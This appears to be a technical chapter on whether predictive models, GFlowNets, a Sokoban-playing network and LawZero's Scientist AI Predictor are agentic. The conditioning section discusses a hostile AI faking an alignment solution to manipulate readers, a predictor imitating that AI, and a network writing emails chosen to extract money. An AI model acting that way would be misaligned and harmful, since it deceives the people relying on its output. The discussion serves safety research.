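This is the original model's prediction conditioned on an optimality variable. Fine-tuning builds in the request for a good outcome, so the user no longer has to type it. As with the hiker's product of forecast and preference, a researcher can't separate the two factors from the new probability alone. A researcher who also has the original model can divide the new probability by the original one and, if training reached the ideal, recover R up to a constant for each prompt.

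### Asking for the work of a better author

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask whether people could get useful work from a powerful predictor without making it an agent. They treat a language model as a model of the world that predicts what a "camera" would show, the camera being the process that collects text from the internet. The predictor takes a prompt as an observation, infers what kind of world would have produced it, and continues the text accordingly. They assume that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never picks an early word to make later ones easier to predict.

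They propose describing situations in which *people* would have written something valuable. They tried this with GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, as most articles with that title would. When they added that the text was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. They stress that a user can only condition on observations, so a prompt can specify that a report claims to solve the problem, but not that the claim is true.

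Their main worry is about asking for too much. The better the requested research is, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it, and that AI might want to manipulate its readers. Similarly, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong chess game was a great human player in 1990 but a computer by 2022. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people solving alignment within a year, and 1 in 1,000 to there being a hostile superintelligence that would publish a convincing fake. If the prompt contains a "solution" dated next year, the fake is ten times as probable as the real thing, so the predictor will most likely write what it expects the hostile AI to write. This imitation could be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent.

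This threatens the whole purpose of the proposal. If hostile AIs are unlikely, the method is safe but the world was fairly safe anyway. If they are likely, the method fails when people need it most. Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies and find a difficulty with each:

| Remedy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Describe a world where AI progress has stopped, perhaps after a disaster at the chip factories | A superintelligence might already exist and could fake the evidence |
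| Train only on older data | The predictor knows less and can answer fewer useful questions |
| Describe a world where developers build AI by a safer method | Somebody has to know which method is safer |
| Ask for many short pieces of research in parallel | More samples can mean more chances of drawing a hostile author |
| Remove all AI-written text from the training data | Some may slip through, and an AI could get people to write for it |
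| Ask only for what people could plausibly produce | The user gives up any greater abilities the predictor has |

They conclude that conditioning might safely yield work at or slightly above human level, but not work beyond what any conceivable human society could do. They treat predictions that affect the predicted outcome as a separate problem.

Douglas and colleagues' later results suggest that a conditioned predictor may also be a weaker agent than the one its user asked for, because it acts as if it had knowledge it lacks and predicts that its own later moves will be poor. They propose using these weaknesses to keep large models from gaining dangerous abilities. The protection would not last if developers then trained the model on its own outputs, which is common practice.

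Even a perfectly accurate predictor can produce agentic output. Suppose the most probable author of the text is an AI that writes to persuade. If readers in the predicted world responded to different arguments, that AI would use different arguments, and the predictor would output them. The predictor's words therefore depend on their expected effects on readers, although it has only computed a posterior. The same is true when the predicted author is a person promoting a cause. Careful conditioning leaves this agency in the output and relies on the predicted author being a human whose aims are reasonably safe.

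## GFlowNets, where sampling from a posterior is learned as a policy

A predictor that only computes a posterior can still write what an author with goals would write. Conversely, a network can contain a policy, rewards and a value function, and use all of them for diagnosis. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a network, the generative flow network or GFlowNet. It was meant for designing molecules, but the method also works for inference.

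### Building an explanation piece by piece

A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of actions, each of which adds one part. Its states are the partly built objects. Every finished object x has a positive weight R(x), called its reward. The network is trained to produce x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the weights, so an object with twice the weight of another should turn up twice as often.

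Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) point out in *GFlowNet Foundations* that if the weight is a prior times a likelihood, the network samples from the posterior, because the posterior is proportional to this product.

Suppose the power fails in a kitchen, and there are only two possible explanations. A storm may have brought down a line, or running the kettle and the heater together may have tripped the fuse.

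| Explanation | Prior | Probability that it cuts the power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Kettle and heater | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The weights are equal, so each explanation has a posterior of 1/2. Their sum, Z = 0.02, is the probability of a power cut.

A network is unnecessary when there are only two explanations. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, sampled diagrams of how five variables depend on one another. Their networks started from a diagram with no arrows and added one arrow at a time, never closing a loop. Five variables allow 29,281 such diagrams, few enough to check the results against the exact posterior. With more variables, there are soon too many diagrams to add up all their weights. The usual alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, makes a long series of small random changes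 to one explanation and can get stuck near the first good one it finds. A GFlowNet does most of its computation during training and then builds each new sample in one short pass.

### The trajectory balance condition

The word "flow" comes from a comparison with water. An amount Z of water enters at the empty object, divides at every state among the possible next states, and should arrive at each finished object x in the amount R(x). The flow through a partial object is the amount that passes through it.

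Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned this into a condition on whole construction paths. For a path from the empty object s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to the finished object x, it requires

Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(x | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀ | s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | x)

- Z is the total weight. Nobody knows it in advance, so the network learns an estimate.
- P_F is the forward policy, which gives the probability of each next step from a partial object.
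- R(x) is the weight of the finished object.
- P_B is the backward policy. It starts from an object and gives the probability of each state that could have come just before it.

The left side is the amount of water that the policy sends down this path, and the right side is the amount that should arrive by it. If the two sides are equal for every path, we can sum each side over all the paths that lead to x. The left side becomes Z times the probability of producing x. The right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of those paths add up to 1. The policy therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z, as intended.

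Each training step samples a path from the network and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. In the kitchen example, the first step can be "storm", which finishes the explanation, or "kettle" or "heater", after which the network has to add the other appliance. Suppose P_B treats either appliance as equally likely to have come last, and an untrained network has the right Z but gives each first step a probability of 1/3. The left side is then about 0.0067 on every path, while the right side is 0.01 for the storm and 0.005 for each of the other paths. Training raises the probability of "storm" to 1/2 and lowers the probability of each appliance to 1/4.

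Real networks rarely reach perfect balance on every path. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the remaining loss to the error in the distribution of finished objects.

### Two paths to the same explanation

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from rewards, gives the wrong result in the kitchen example unless we change the rewards. Its entropy-regularised form maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as the posterior in Levine's tutorial does. When outcomes are certain, the best policy therefore follows each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

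The obvious reward, log R(x) for finishing x and zero for every earlier step, can make the policy sample explanations with the wrong probabilities. All three paths in the kitchen example have a total reward of log 0.01, so the policy takes each with probability 1/3. Two of them end in "kettle and heater", so the policy produces that explanation with probability 2/3, although its posterior probability is 1/2.

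Bengio, Jain and colleagues proved that this method produces x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths that lead to x. A diagram with ten arrows can be built in 3,628,800 orders and a diagram with one arrow in only one, so if the two had equal weight, this bias would make the first appear about 3.6 million times as often.

The bias disappears when all objects have the same number of paths. This is true of text that a language model writes from left to right, since each text has only one path. Deleu and colleagues give the example of assigning values to a fixed set of variables in any order. With six variables, every finished assignment has 720 paths, so the factor of 720 cancels out when the probabilities are normalized.

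*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) showed that GFlowNets and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning can be equivalent even when an object can be reached by several paths. Researchers had previously concluded that the equivalence held only when each object had a single path. The paper adds a reward of log P_B(s | s′) to each step from s to s′. For the step that adds the second appliance, this reward is log 1/2, or about −0.69. The other steps in the kitchen get log 1 = 0, because each leads to a state that can be reached in only one way.

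| Path | exp(total reward), uncorrected | Probability | exp(total reward), corrected | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.01 | 1/2 |
| Kettle, then heater | 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.005 | 1/4 |
| Heater, then kettle | 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.005 | 1/4 |

The two appliance paths now share the weight of one explanation, and each explanation has a probability of 1/2. The paths don't have to share that weight equally. If P_B gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the policy would follow them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.05, which still add up to 1/2. Deleu and colleagues generalise the result by showing that only the total correction along a path matters, not how it is divided among the steps.

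### The same quantities under two names

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that with the corrected rewards, the best policy in reinforcement learning is exactly the GFlowNet's forward policy, and the value of a state is the logarithm of its flow. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, set out the translation as a dictionary, to which we can add the numbers from the kitchen:

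| GFlowNet | Reinforcement learning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Forward policy | Policy | Storm 1/2, kettle 1/4, heater 1/4 |
| log P_B | Reward for a step | −0.69 for adding the second appliance |
| log R(x) | Reward at the end | log 0.01 for either explanation |
| log of a state's flow | Value of the state | log 0.005 for "kettle" |
| log Z | Value of the starting state | log 0.02 |

These values obey the soft Bellman equation. The starting state, for example, is worth log(0.01 + 0.005 + 0.005) = log 0.02.

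The learning algorithms correspond too. Deleu and colleagues prove that trajectory balance, when extended to parts of paths, has the same loss function, up to a constant factor, as path consistency learning, an established reinforcement learning method. Detailed balance, the version for single steps, matches soft Q-learning. In one test, they trained networks to build evolutionary trees for six collections of biological sequences and measured the correlation between the trees' log-probabilities and their rewards. The correlations differed by at most 0.045 between matched methods and by up to 0.28 between methods from different pairs.

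One might still hope to separate the two by their aims, since a GFlowNet matches a target and an agent maximises something. The mathematics does not support this distinction. Tiapkin and colleagues show that with the corrected rewards, the value of any policy π at the start, entropy bonus included, is

V(π) = log Z − (divergence of the policy's paths from the target paths)

Maximising the value is therefore the same task as matching the target, and the policy that samples the posterior exactly has the highest possible value.

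Sampling requires both the entropy bonus and the step rewards. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues show that without them, reinforcement learning searches for the single object with the highest weight. When the weight is a prior times a likelihood, that object is the most probable explanation, so the method does MAP inference instead. They say this explains the poor results that Bengio, Jain and colleagues got in 2021 with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that companies now commonly use to fine-tune language models. With both terms included, the algorithm outperformed the standard GFlowNet methods on a range of benchmarks.

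### What the actions refer to

Someone who reverse-engineered the trained kitchen network would find a policy, rewards for its steps and a value function that obeys a Bellman equation. If they did not know what the states represented, they could easily mistake the network for an agent that turns appliances on and off.

The network does plan, in the sense of selecting actions by the outcomes they lead to. It chooses "kettle" a quarter of the time because of the finished explanation that choice leads to. But adding "kettle" affects only the explanation. The value of log 0.005 measures how much of the posterior weight passes through a half-finished explanation, not whether a kettle should be on. The penalty of −0.69 only prevents double counting.

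In an online tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) call such steps "internal actions", meaning computational choices such as what to attend to or what to retrieve from memory. They say the reward is also internal, unlike in typical reinforcement learning, because it comes from the system's own model of the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest using GFlowNets in this way for inference in a Scientist AI, where the objects are explanations of data.

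Suppose the household would buy a generator after hearing "storm" and a new heater after hearing "kettle and heater". If we changed only what they would buy, the priors and likelihoods would stay the same, and so would the network's answers. By the test from the first section, the network is not agentic, even though it has a policy. So it is a mistake to infer agency about the outside world from a policy or a value function.

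The value function that guides a sampler can belong to a policy that pursues no goal. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) links GFlowNets to the evaluation of a policy that acts at random. In the two-door example, the doors were worth 0.6 and 0.5 to a visitor who chose rooms by coin toss. A sampler that chooses between the doors in that ratio, and then between the rooms behind the chosen door in proportion to their weights, samples every room in proportion to its weight.

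GFlowNets can also be described without mentioning inference or rewards. *Your GFlowNet Secretly Learns an Optimal Transport Plan* (2026) proves that one GFlowNet problem is equivalent to optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from given sources to destinations as cheaply as possible. This description applies even if the network isn't being used to move goods.

A network's surroundings offer some clues about what its actions refer to. Adding a part always succeeds in a GFlowNet, so the policy cannot count on luck as the courier at the mountain pass could. Deleu and colleagues limit their equivalence to this case and note that researchers have not agreed on how to extend GFlowNets to random outcomes. A policy that receives new sensor readings between steps, and whose actions sometimes fail, is more likely to be dealing with the outside world. But a policy without these features is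 not necessarily harmless, because the object it builds might itself be a plan.

### When the finished object leaves the computer

The robot in the corridor could get its instructions from a GFlowNet. The network would build a list of two moves, with a high weight for "right, right" and a tiny one for every other list. Each action adds a word to the list, so the robot doesn't move while the list stays in memory. If the robot then carries out the finished list, the words determine where it goes. The robot could instead carry out each word as soon as the network adds it, in which case adding "right" and moving right would be the same event.

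Messages and programs raise the same problem. A network might write emails word by word, weighting each email by the estimated chance that its reader will send money. Once an email is sent, those word choices affect the reader. The weights, and so the emails, depend on how readers would respond, which makes the network agentic. Similarly, a network that writes a program line by line is choosing what a computer will do after someone installs it. The tutorial by Bengio, Malkin and Jain includes both plans and programs among the things a GFlowNet can build.

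Releasing an object is not enough to make the network agentic, because the weight also matters. An explanation of a power cut has effects once somebody reads it, but the network did not choose it for those effects. A weight that measures only how well an email fits a collection of old emails would not refer to the email's effects either, though the network might then imitate a writer who was trying to get money.

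Designing molecules, the task GFlowNets were invented for, is an intermediate case. The weight is an estimate of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, so it reflects what the chemists want and is not a posterior probability. They can make the network more selective by raising the weight to a power. Tiapkin and colleagues tested powers from 4 to 16. At a power of 10, a molecule with twice the score should turn up 1,024 times as often. Like the route app, the network ranks its outputs by what they would do if somebody used them. In the procedure that Bengio, Jain and colleagues describe, a laboratory tests batches of the proposed molecules and the results are used to update the weights. If a machine made every molecule the network proposed, each choice of a fragment would help determine which substances were made.

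*SkillFlow* (2026) applies GFlowNet training to openly agentic work, which it calls "agentic orchestration". Its appendix contains another proof that such training is equivalent to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

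## A Sokoban network whose planning was traced in its weights

The network in the kitchen example had a policy whose actions only built an explanation. Researchers have studied a network whose actions push boxes around a board in the puzzle game Sokoban. They found a plan inside it and traced much of the plan's construction to particular weights. Other researchers, using similar methods, have found Bayesian beliefs inside networks that predict symbols.

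### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled board and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level impossible. Levels in Boxoban, a standard collection, have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design for such games. Their best version has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. A layer updates the number on a square from the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. The weights for this update form a "kernel", which is the same for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps the channels' contents for the next move, so they also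 serve as memory.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels of the game. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for each step. They did not program in a model of the game or a method of planning.

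### A plan that predicts moves 50 steps ahead

Guez and colleagues had already concluded from the network's behaviour that it plans. For instance, it solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the plan itself by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict which way a box would next leave each square. The probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

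A network could contain a readable plan that has no effect on its moves, so the researchers changed the activations on a square until the probe gave a different direction. On average, the box then moved in the new direction 49.3 per cent of the time. In many of the failures, that direction would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate was 82.5 per cent. Edits using a similar probe for the player's steps had much less effect, succeeding 20.7 per cent of the time by the same lenient measure. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan.

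The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1. The circles evidently give the network time to compute before it makes a push that it cannot undo. Most of them begin in the first five steps of a level. The plan's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 51 at the start of a circle and 68 at comparable moments outside circles, but it then improved faster in the circles, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. In networks that they retrained with a smaller penalty for doing nothing, standing still replaced some of the circling.

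Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another network of the same design at about the same time. They counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence. To test whether plans influenced actions, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with two such routes for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They edited its memory so that the probe read "never" along the short route and pointed towards the long one. With edits to the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and the box in 80.6 per cent. With random edits of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

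The evidence that the network evaluates plans was weaker. Bush and colleagues showed examples in which the decoded plan first followed an impossible route and then changed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded that the network does not compare plans and choose the one with the highest value, because they could not find a stored value for each plan.

### How the weights build a path

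Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that single channels hold the plan, so no probe is needed to read it. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels, which hold the paths of boxes or the player. Erasing the values these 59 carried over from the previous step cut the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3 per cent.

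The weights build a path as follows.

1. Kernels that read the picture of the board put high numbers on squares near the boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels copy these numbers one square further in the channel's direction. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other kernels copy a number into the channel for a different direction, which makes the path turn. These are weaker, so a path runs straight on where it can.
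3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, which stop the extension.
4. The extension kernels also carry negative numbers back along a path that has hit an obstacle. This erases its last few squares, and another path can grow instead.
5. Where paths in different directions compete for a square, each channel subtracts from the others until only the strongest remains.

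They tested the fourth step on a level where the path from the target ran into a wall. When they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the path stayed and the network tried to connect it to the box through the wall. They then made the same edit in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a plan was about to collapse. The edit preserved the plan in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent for channels that hold about the next ten moves. They tested the fifth step on a level with two equally good routes, "down then right" and "right then down". One route normally suppressed the other within two moves, but both stayed active after they cut the connections between the two channels.

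The competition affects only the channels for the next ten moves or so. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

To turn the plan into a move, the network copies the box's path into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. Further channels pick out the player's next step. Overriding the last of these changed the move as intended in 99.7 per cent of cases.

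The network usually takes the shorter route, but only because shorter routes connect first. No channel records how long a route is. The researchers loaded the network's memory with two unfinished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each lacked its last two squares, the network took the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter.

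The 2025 account revises the tentative conclusion of 2024. The network does hold competing paths, but it selects between them through a race as they grow rather than by comparing the total reward of finished plans. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They found similar kernels in four other training runs. They cannot yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

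Two papers continue this work. *Looped Actor* (2026) introduces a network that repeats its internal computation and solves more Boxoban levels than the DRC. The paper uses probes to look for the best plan in the network's internal states as the number of repetitions increases. This tests whether the plan can be read from those states, not whether it drives the moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), the best Sokoban network with a memory between moves had four layers and earned more reward than the best one without, which had eight. One would expect this if part of the plan carries over from one move to the next.

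### Longer plans on a larger board

The layers apply the same kernels to every square, so they can run on a board of any size. Only the part that outputs the move depends on the original 10 by 10 grid, and Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe. On a 40 by 40 level, the paths faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. When they multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the paths reached further and the network solved the level.

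A simplified calculation shows why such a small change is enough. Suppose a path keeps 80 per cent of its strength with each new square. After 12 squares, it has 0.8¹² = 7 per cent left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share it keeps to 96 per cent, and 61 per cent is left after 12 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 would make the strength grow by 12 per cent per square, so even mistaken paths would be hard to erase. At 1.4, the real network's plan did get stuck in a loop while other activations changed erratically. (The main text of the paper gives 1.4 as the successful factor, but the detailed results in its appendix support 1.2.)

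### Local updates and message passing

The path channels look much like the message passing that solved the corridor problem. Every square combines numbers from its neighbours by the same rule, and information spreads forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. The strongest direction wins, which resembles how planning takes a maximum over actions where ordinary belief propagation takes a sum.

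Belief propagation, however, multiplies probabilities, so a message of 0 rules out a dead end immediately. The network adds positive and negative numbers and squashes the result into a limited range, and to erase a path, a negative number has to travel back along it.

The network also lacks a safeguard against counting the same information twice. In the first section's example, each soldier in the line tells a neighbour only about the men on his other side, so that no man is counted more than once. A kernel uses the whole number on a neighbouring square, including any part that came from the square it is updating.

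Finally, the updates are not entirely local, because the network also feeds each channel's average and maximum over the whole board into its next step. Nobody has shown that the path channels approximate a posterior in any model of the game. Bush and colleagues called the procedure "bidirectional search", which describes it better than "inference" does.

### Beliefs in networks that predict symbols

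The work on beliefs starts from hidden Markov models, the processes with unseen states and visible symbols from earlier sections. The best predictor tracks the posterior over the unseen states, called the belief state. With three states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a process called Mess3, whose possible beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, and a linear probe of its activations reproduced the fractal.

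A second process let Shai and colleagues distinguish beliefs from predictions, because several beliefs about it lead to the same probabilities for the next symbol. The network represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The researchers noted that they had not tested whether the network uses these representations to do Bayesian updates.

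Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, gave an account of the weights. Exact updating takes one symbol after another, but the attention step in a transformer handles all earlier symbols at once. In their one-layer networks, it computes approximately

starting belief + Σ (belief given one earlier symbol − starting belief)

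with one correction for each earlier symbol. The corrections fade with distance, in one network by a factor of 0.55 per position. The next part of the layer then turns this sum into something close to the correct belief.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They prompted each model with random sequences of 20,000 letters, each sequence generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these hidden Markov models were new and so unlikely to be in the training data. For each sequence, they fitted a linear probe on 1,000 positions near the end and tested it on 4,000 others. At the best layer, the probe recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they shuffled the beliefs, it recovered almost nothing.

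They then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with one from a different letter sequence. The model's prediction changed to match the new belief, and in the later layers it was about as accurate for that belief as the unedited model was for the original. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. They caution that a belief also contains the prediction for the next letter, which could have caused the change.

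A model can predict well without representing a belief about the hidden state. Balcells and colleagues found that one of their models typically predicted only about as well as a formula that uses the last three to five letters. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a small transformer on one hidden Markov model and found that it did use such a formula, with weights close to those of the best predictor based on the last eight symbols. They also compared 12 language models with standard algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single algorithm matched the language models in every case.

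### Readable information that the network does not use

Both lines of work needed edits because probes can mislead. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) re-examined the Mess3 network from 2024. An ordinary probe read the beliefs almost perfectly, with an error of 0.00009. But when they edited the network along the directions this probe had found, its predictions hardly changed, and their mean squared error from the correct ones was 0.214. A probe with a penalty on large weights read the beliefs about 40 times less accurately, yet edits along its directions reduced the error to 0.002. So the network does use its beliefs, but not along the directions the ordinary probe found.

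They explain this with the formula for the weight that a probe gives to one direction of activity:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty)

Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a large weight by accident. For example, a direction with a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1 gets 0.2. A penalty of 0.001 reduces the first weight to 0.01 and leaves the second almost unchanged.

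Taufeeque and colleagues found a milder form of the same fault in the Sokoban probes, which gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the path channels directly raised the success rate from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent for boxes and from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent for the player.

### Why one is a plan and the other a belief

The two lines of work rest on similar kinds of evidence:

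| | Sokoban networks | Symbol predictors |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers looked for in the activations | The network's own later moves | The posterior, calculated from the symbols so far |
| What an edit changed | Moves, and so the board | Probabilities of the next symbol |
| Test of a successful edit | The player or box goes the new way | The prediction matches the new belief |
| What the weights do | Extend, erase and select paths | Add up fading corrections |

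The evidence for beliefs is more exact, because the experimenters know the right answer. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), for example, derives the exact prediction a network should make after an edit that makes it represent the process as being in a particular hidden state. The Sokoban researchers had no such formula, but they could watch how an edit changed the rest of a game.

The researchers also relied on facts from outside the network when they used the word "plan". They labelled a channel "box right" by comparing its activations with where boxes later went. They also knew that the network's output moved the player and that training had rewarded the network for finishing levels.

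Suppose a website records the network's games, feeds the images to an exact copy of the network, and shows viewers the copy's output as a forecast of the next move. If the original always makes the move with the highest output, every forecast is right. The copy has the same weights and activations, but its path channels now represent a prediction of another player's moves. Under the working definition, only the original is agentic, because the copy's output has no effect on the boxes.

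The internal structure still narrows the possibilities. Paths grow from the targets and die out at walls, so the network must be selecting routes by where they lead, either for itself or as a model of a player. Finding parts of the network that correspond to agents would not show which. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers only to predict the symbols that two simple automata exchange, and found a separate belief about each automaton. They also prove that any pair of random sequences can be described as two agents reacting to each other, whatever produced them.

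To tell the two copies of the Sokoban network apart, an inspector would have to override the output and see whether the boxes move differently. Adding a wall to the picture would not distinguish them, because both outputs would change in the same way.

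## The Scientist AI Predictor and its conditions for prediction without goals

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is designing the Scientist AI around a component called the Predictor, which would only estimate how probable statements are. LawZero hopes to settle before training whether its system will plan for itself or only model planners, and it has published the conditions under which it expects the Predictor to have no goals.

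The design responds to how companies train today's language models. Companies first train the models to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then reward the models for answers that people approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both steps can create "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They set out requirements, arguments and proofs for a Predictor, but do not report training one.

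### The parts of the system

The Predictor receives a statement, perhaps with context, and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 gets 0.05. A language model instead computes probabilities of the next word. The Predictor's target is a posterior over causal models of the world, given a fixed set of training data and a prior that favours short descriptions.

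Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into two kinds of record. Measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. If someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a language model would become more likely to repeat it, while the Predictor would only learn more about the people who say so. LawZero has specified what contextualization must achieve but has not published a finished algorithm for it.

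A system that learned only from records of what people said might end up predicting what people say. To prevent this, LawZero requires the system to consider "X is true" as a possible cause whenever the data contain "A wrote that X", and to give that cause a probability. Users then ask about X itself, in the wording used only for facts in the data, and should get the probability that X is true.

A second component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved causes that bear on a question. Suppose the question is whether an old bridge will close this year, and the Explainer suggests that the main cable has rusted. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, and gives closure a probability of 0.8 if the cable has rusted and 0.1 if it hasn't. The answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Fornasiere and colleagues do not require the Explainer to be neutral, because the Predictor supplies all the probabilities.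 This is safest when those probabilities are consistent with one another, since every suggested cause then leads to the same answer. If they are inconsistent, a biased choice of causes could shift the answer.

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, controls what happens to the Predictor's answer. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a guardrail check, in which the same Predictor estimates the risk that releasing it would lead to a harm the designers have named. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether three steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent, but the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction".

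The guardrail measures how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, changes the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, releasing the answer would add 3.7 to the log-odds. The scaffold withholds any answer that adds more than a chosen threshold.

### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars from the first section: affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness, and intelligence (which covers learning, memory and reasoning). A language model with internet access can send emails and run programs, so it has more affordances than a kitchen scale, which can only display a weight.

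In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that removing any one pillar greatly reduces the danger. An intelligent system with strong goals but no way to act cannot change anything, and a powerful system without goals has no reason to use its power in any particular way. The Scientist AI is supposed to keep its intelligence but have few affordances and lack goal-directedness. They restrict two pillars because safety measures need redundancy.

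Limiting the predictor's affordances offers less protection than it seems to, because a government may act on even a single probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through its users. Safety therefore depends mostly on removing goal-directedness.

### Conditions on queries, variables, outputs and training

| Type | Condition |
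|---|---|
| Queries | Public users ask only in "fact mode" and never about how agents would behave. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries. |
| Variables | The released answer is a separate variable, which the model treats as set by an intervention. |
| Outputs | The system releases a probability or abstains. |
| Training | The dataset is fixed, and training is consequence-invariant. |

Fact mode is the wording that contextualization reserves for facts. The ban on questions about agents closes a loophole in it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a user who asks what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. The question is factual, but a true answer would be a plan. They are optimistic that these two restrictions, with another copy of the system filtering the queries, may be enough for a safe public interface. The toxin question suggests that the guardrail would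 still be needed, because the question would pass both restrictions. It is factual and asks what would follow from three steps, not what an agent would do.

The ban restricts only what the public may ask. The Predictor still has to model agents, because to estimate harm, the guardrail must predict what people will do with an answer.

The condition on variables applies the remedy for the delusions of sequence predictors to the figure the Predictor releases. Setting that figure may change the Predictor's probabilities for the future but not for the past.

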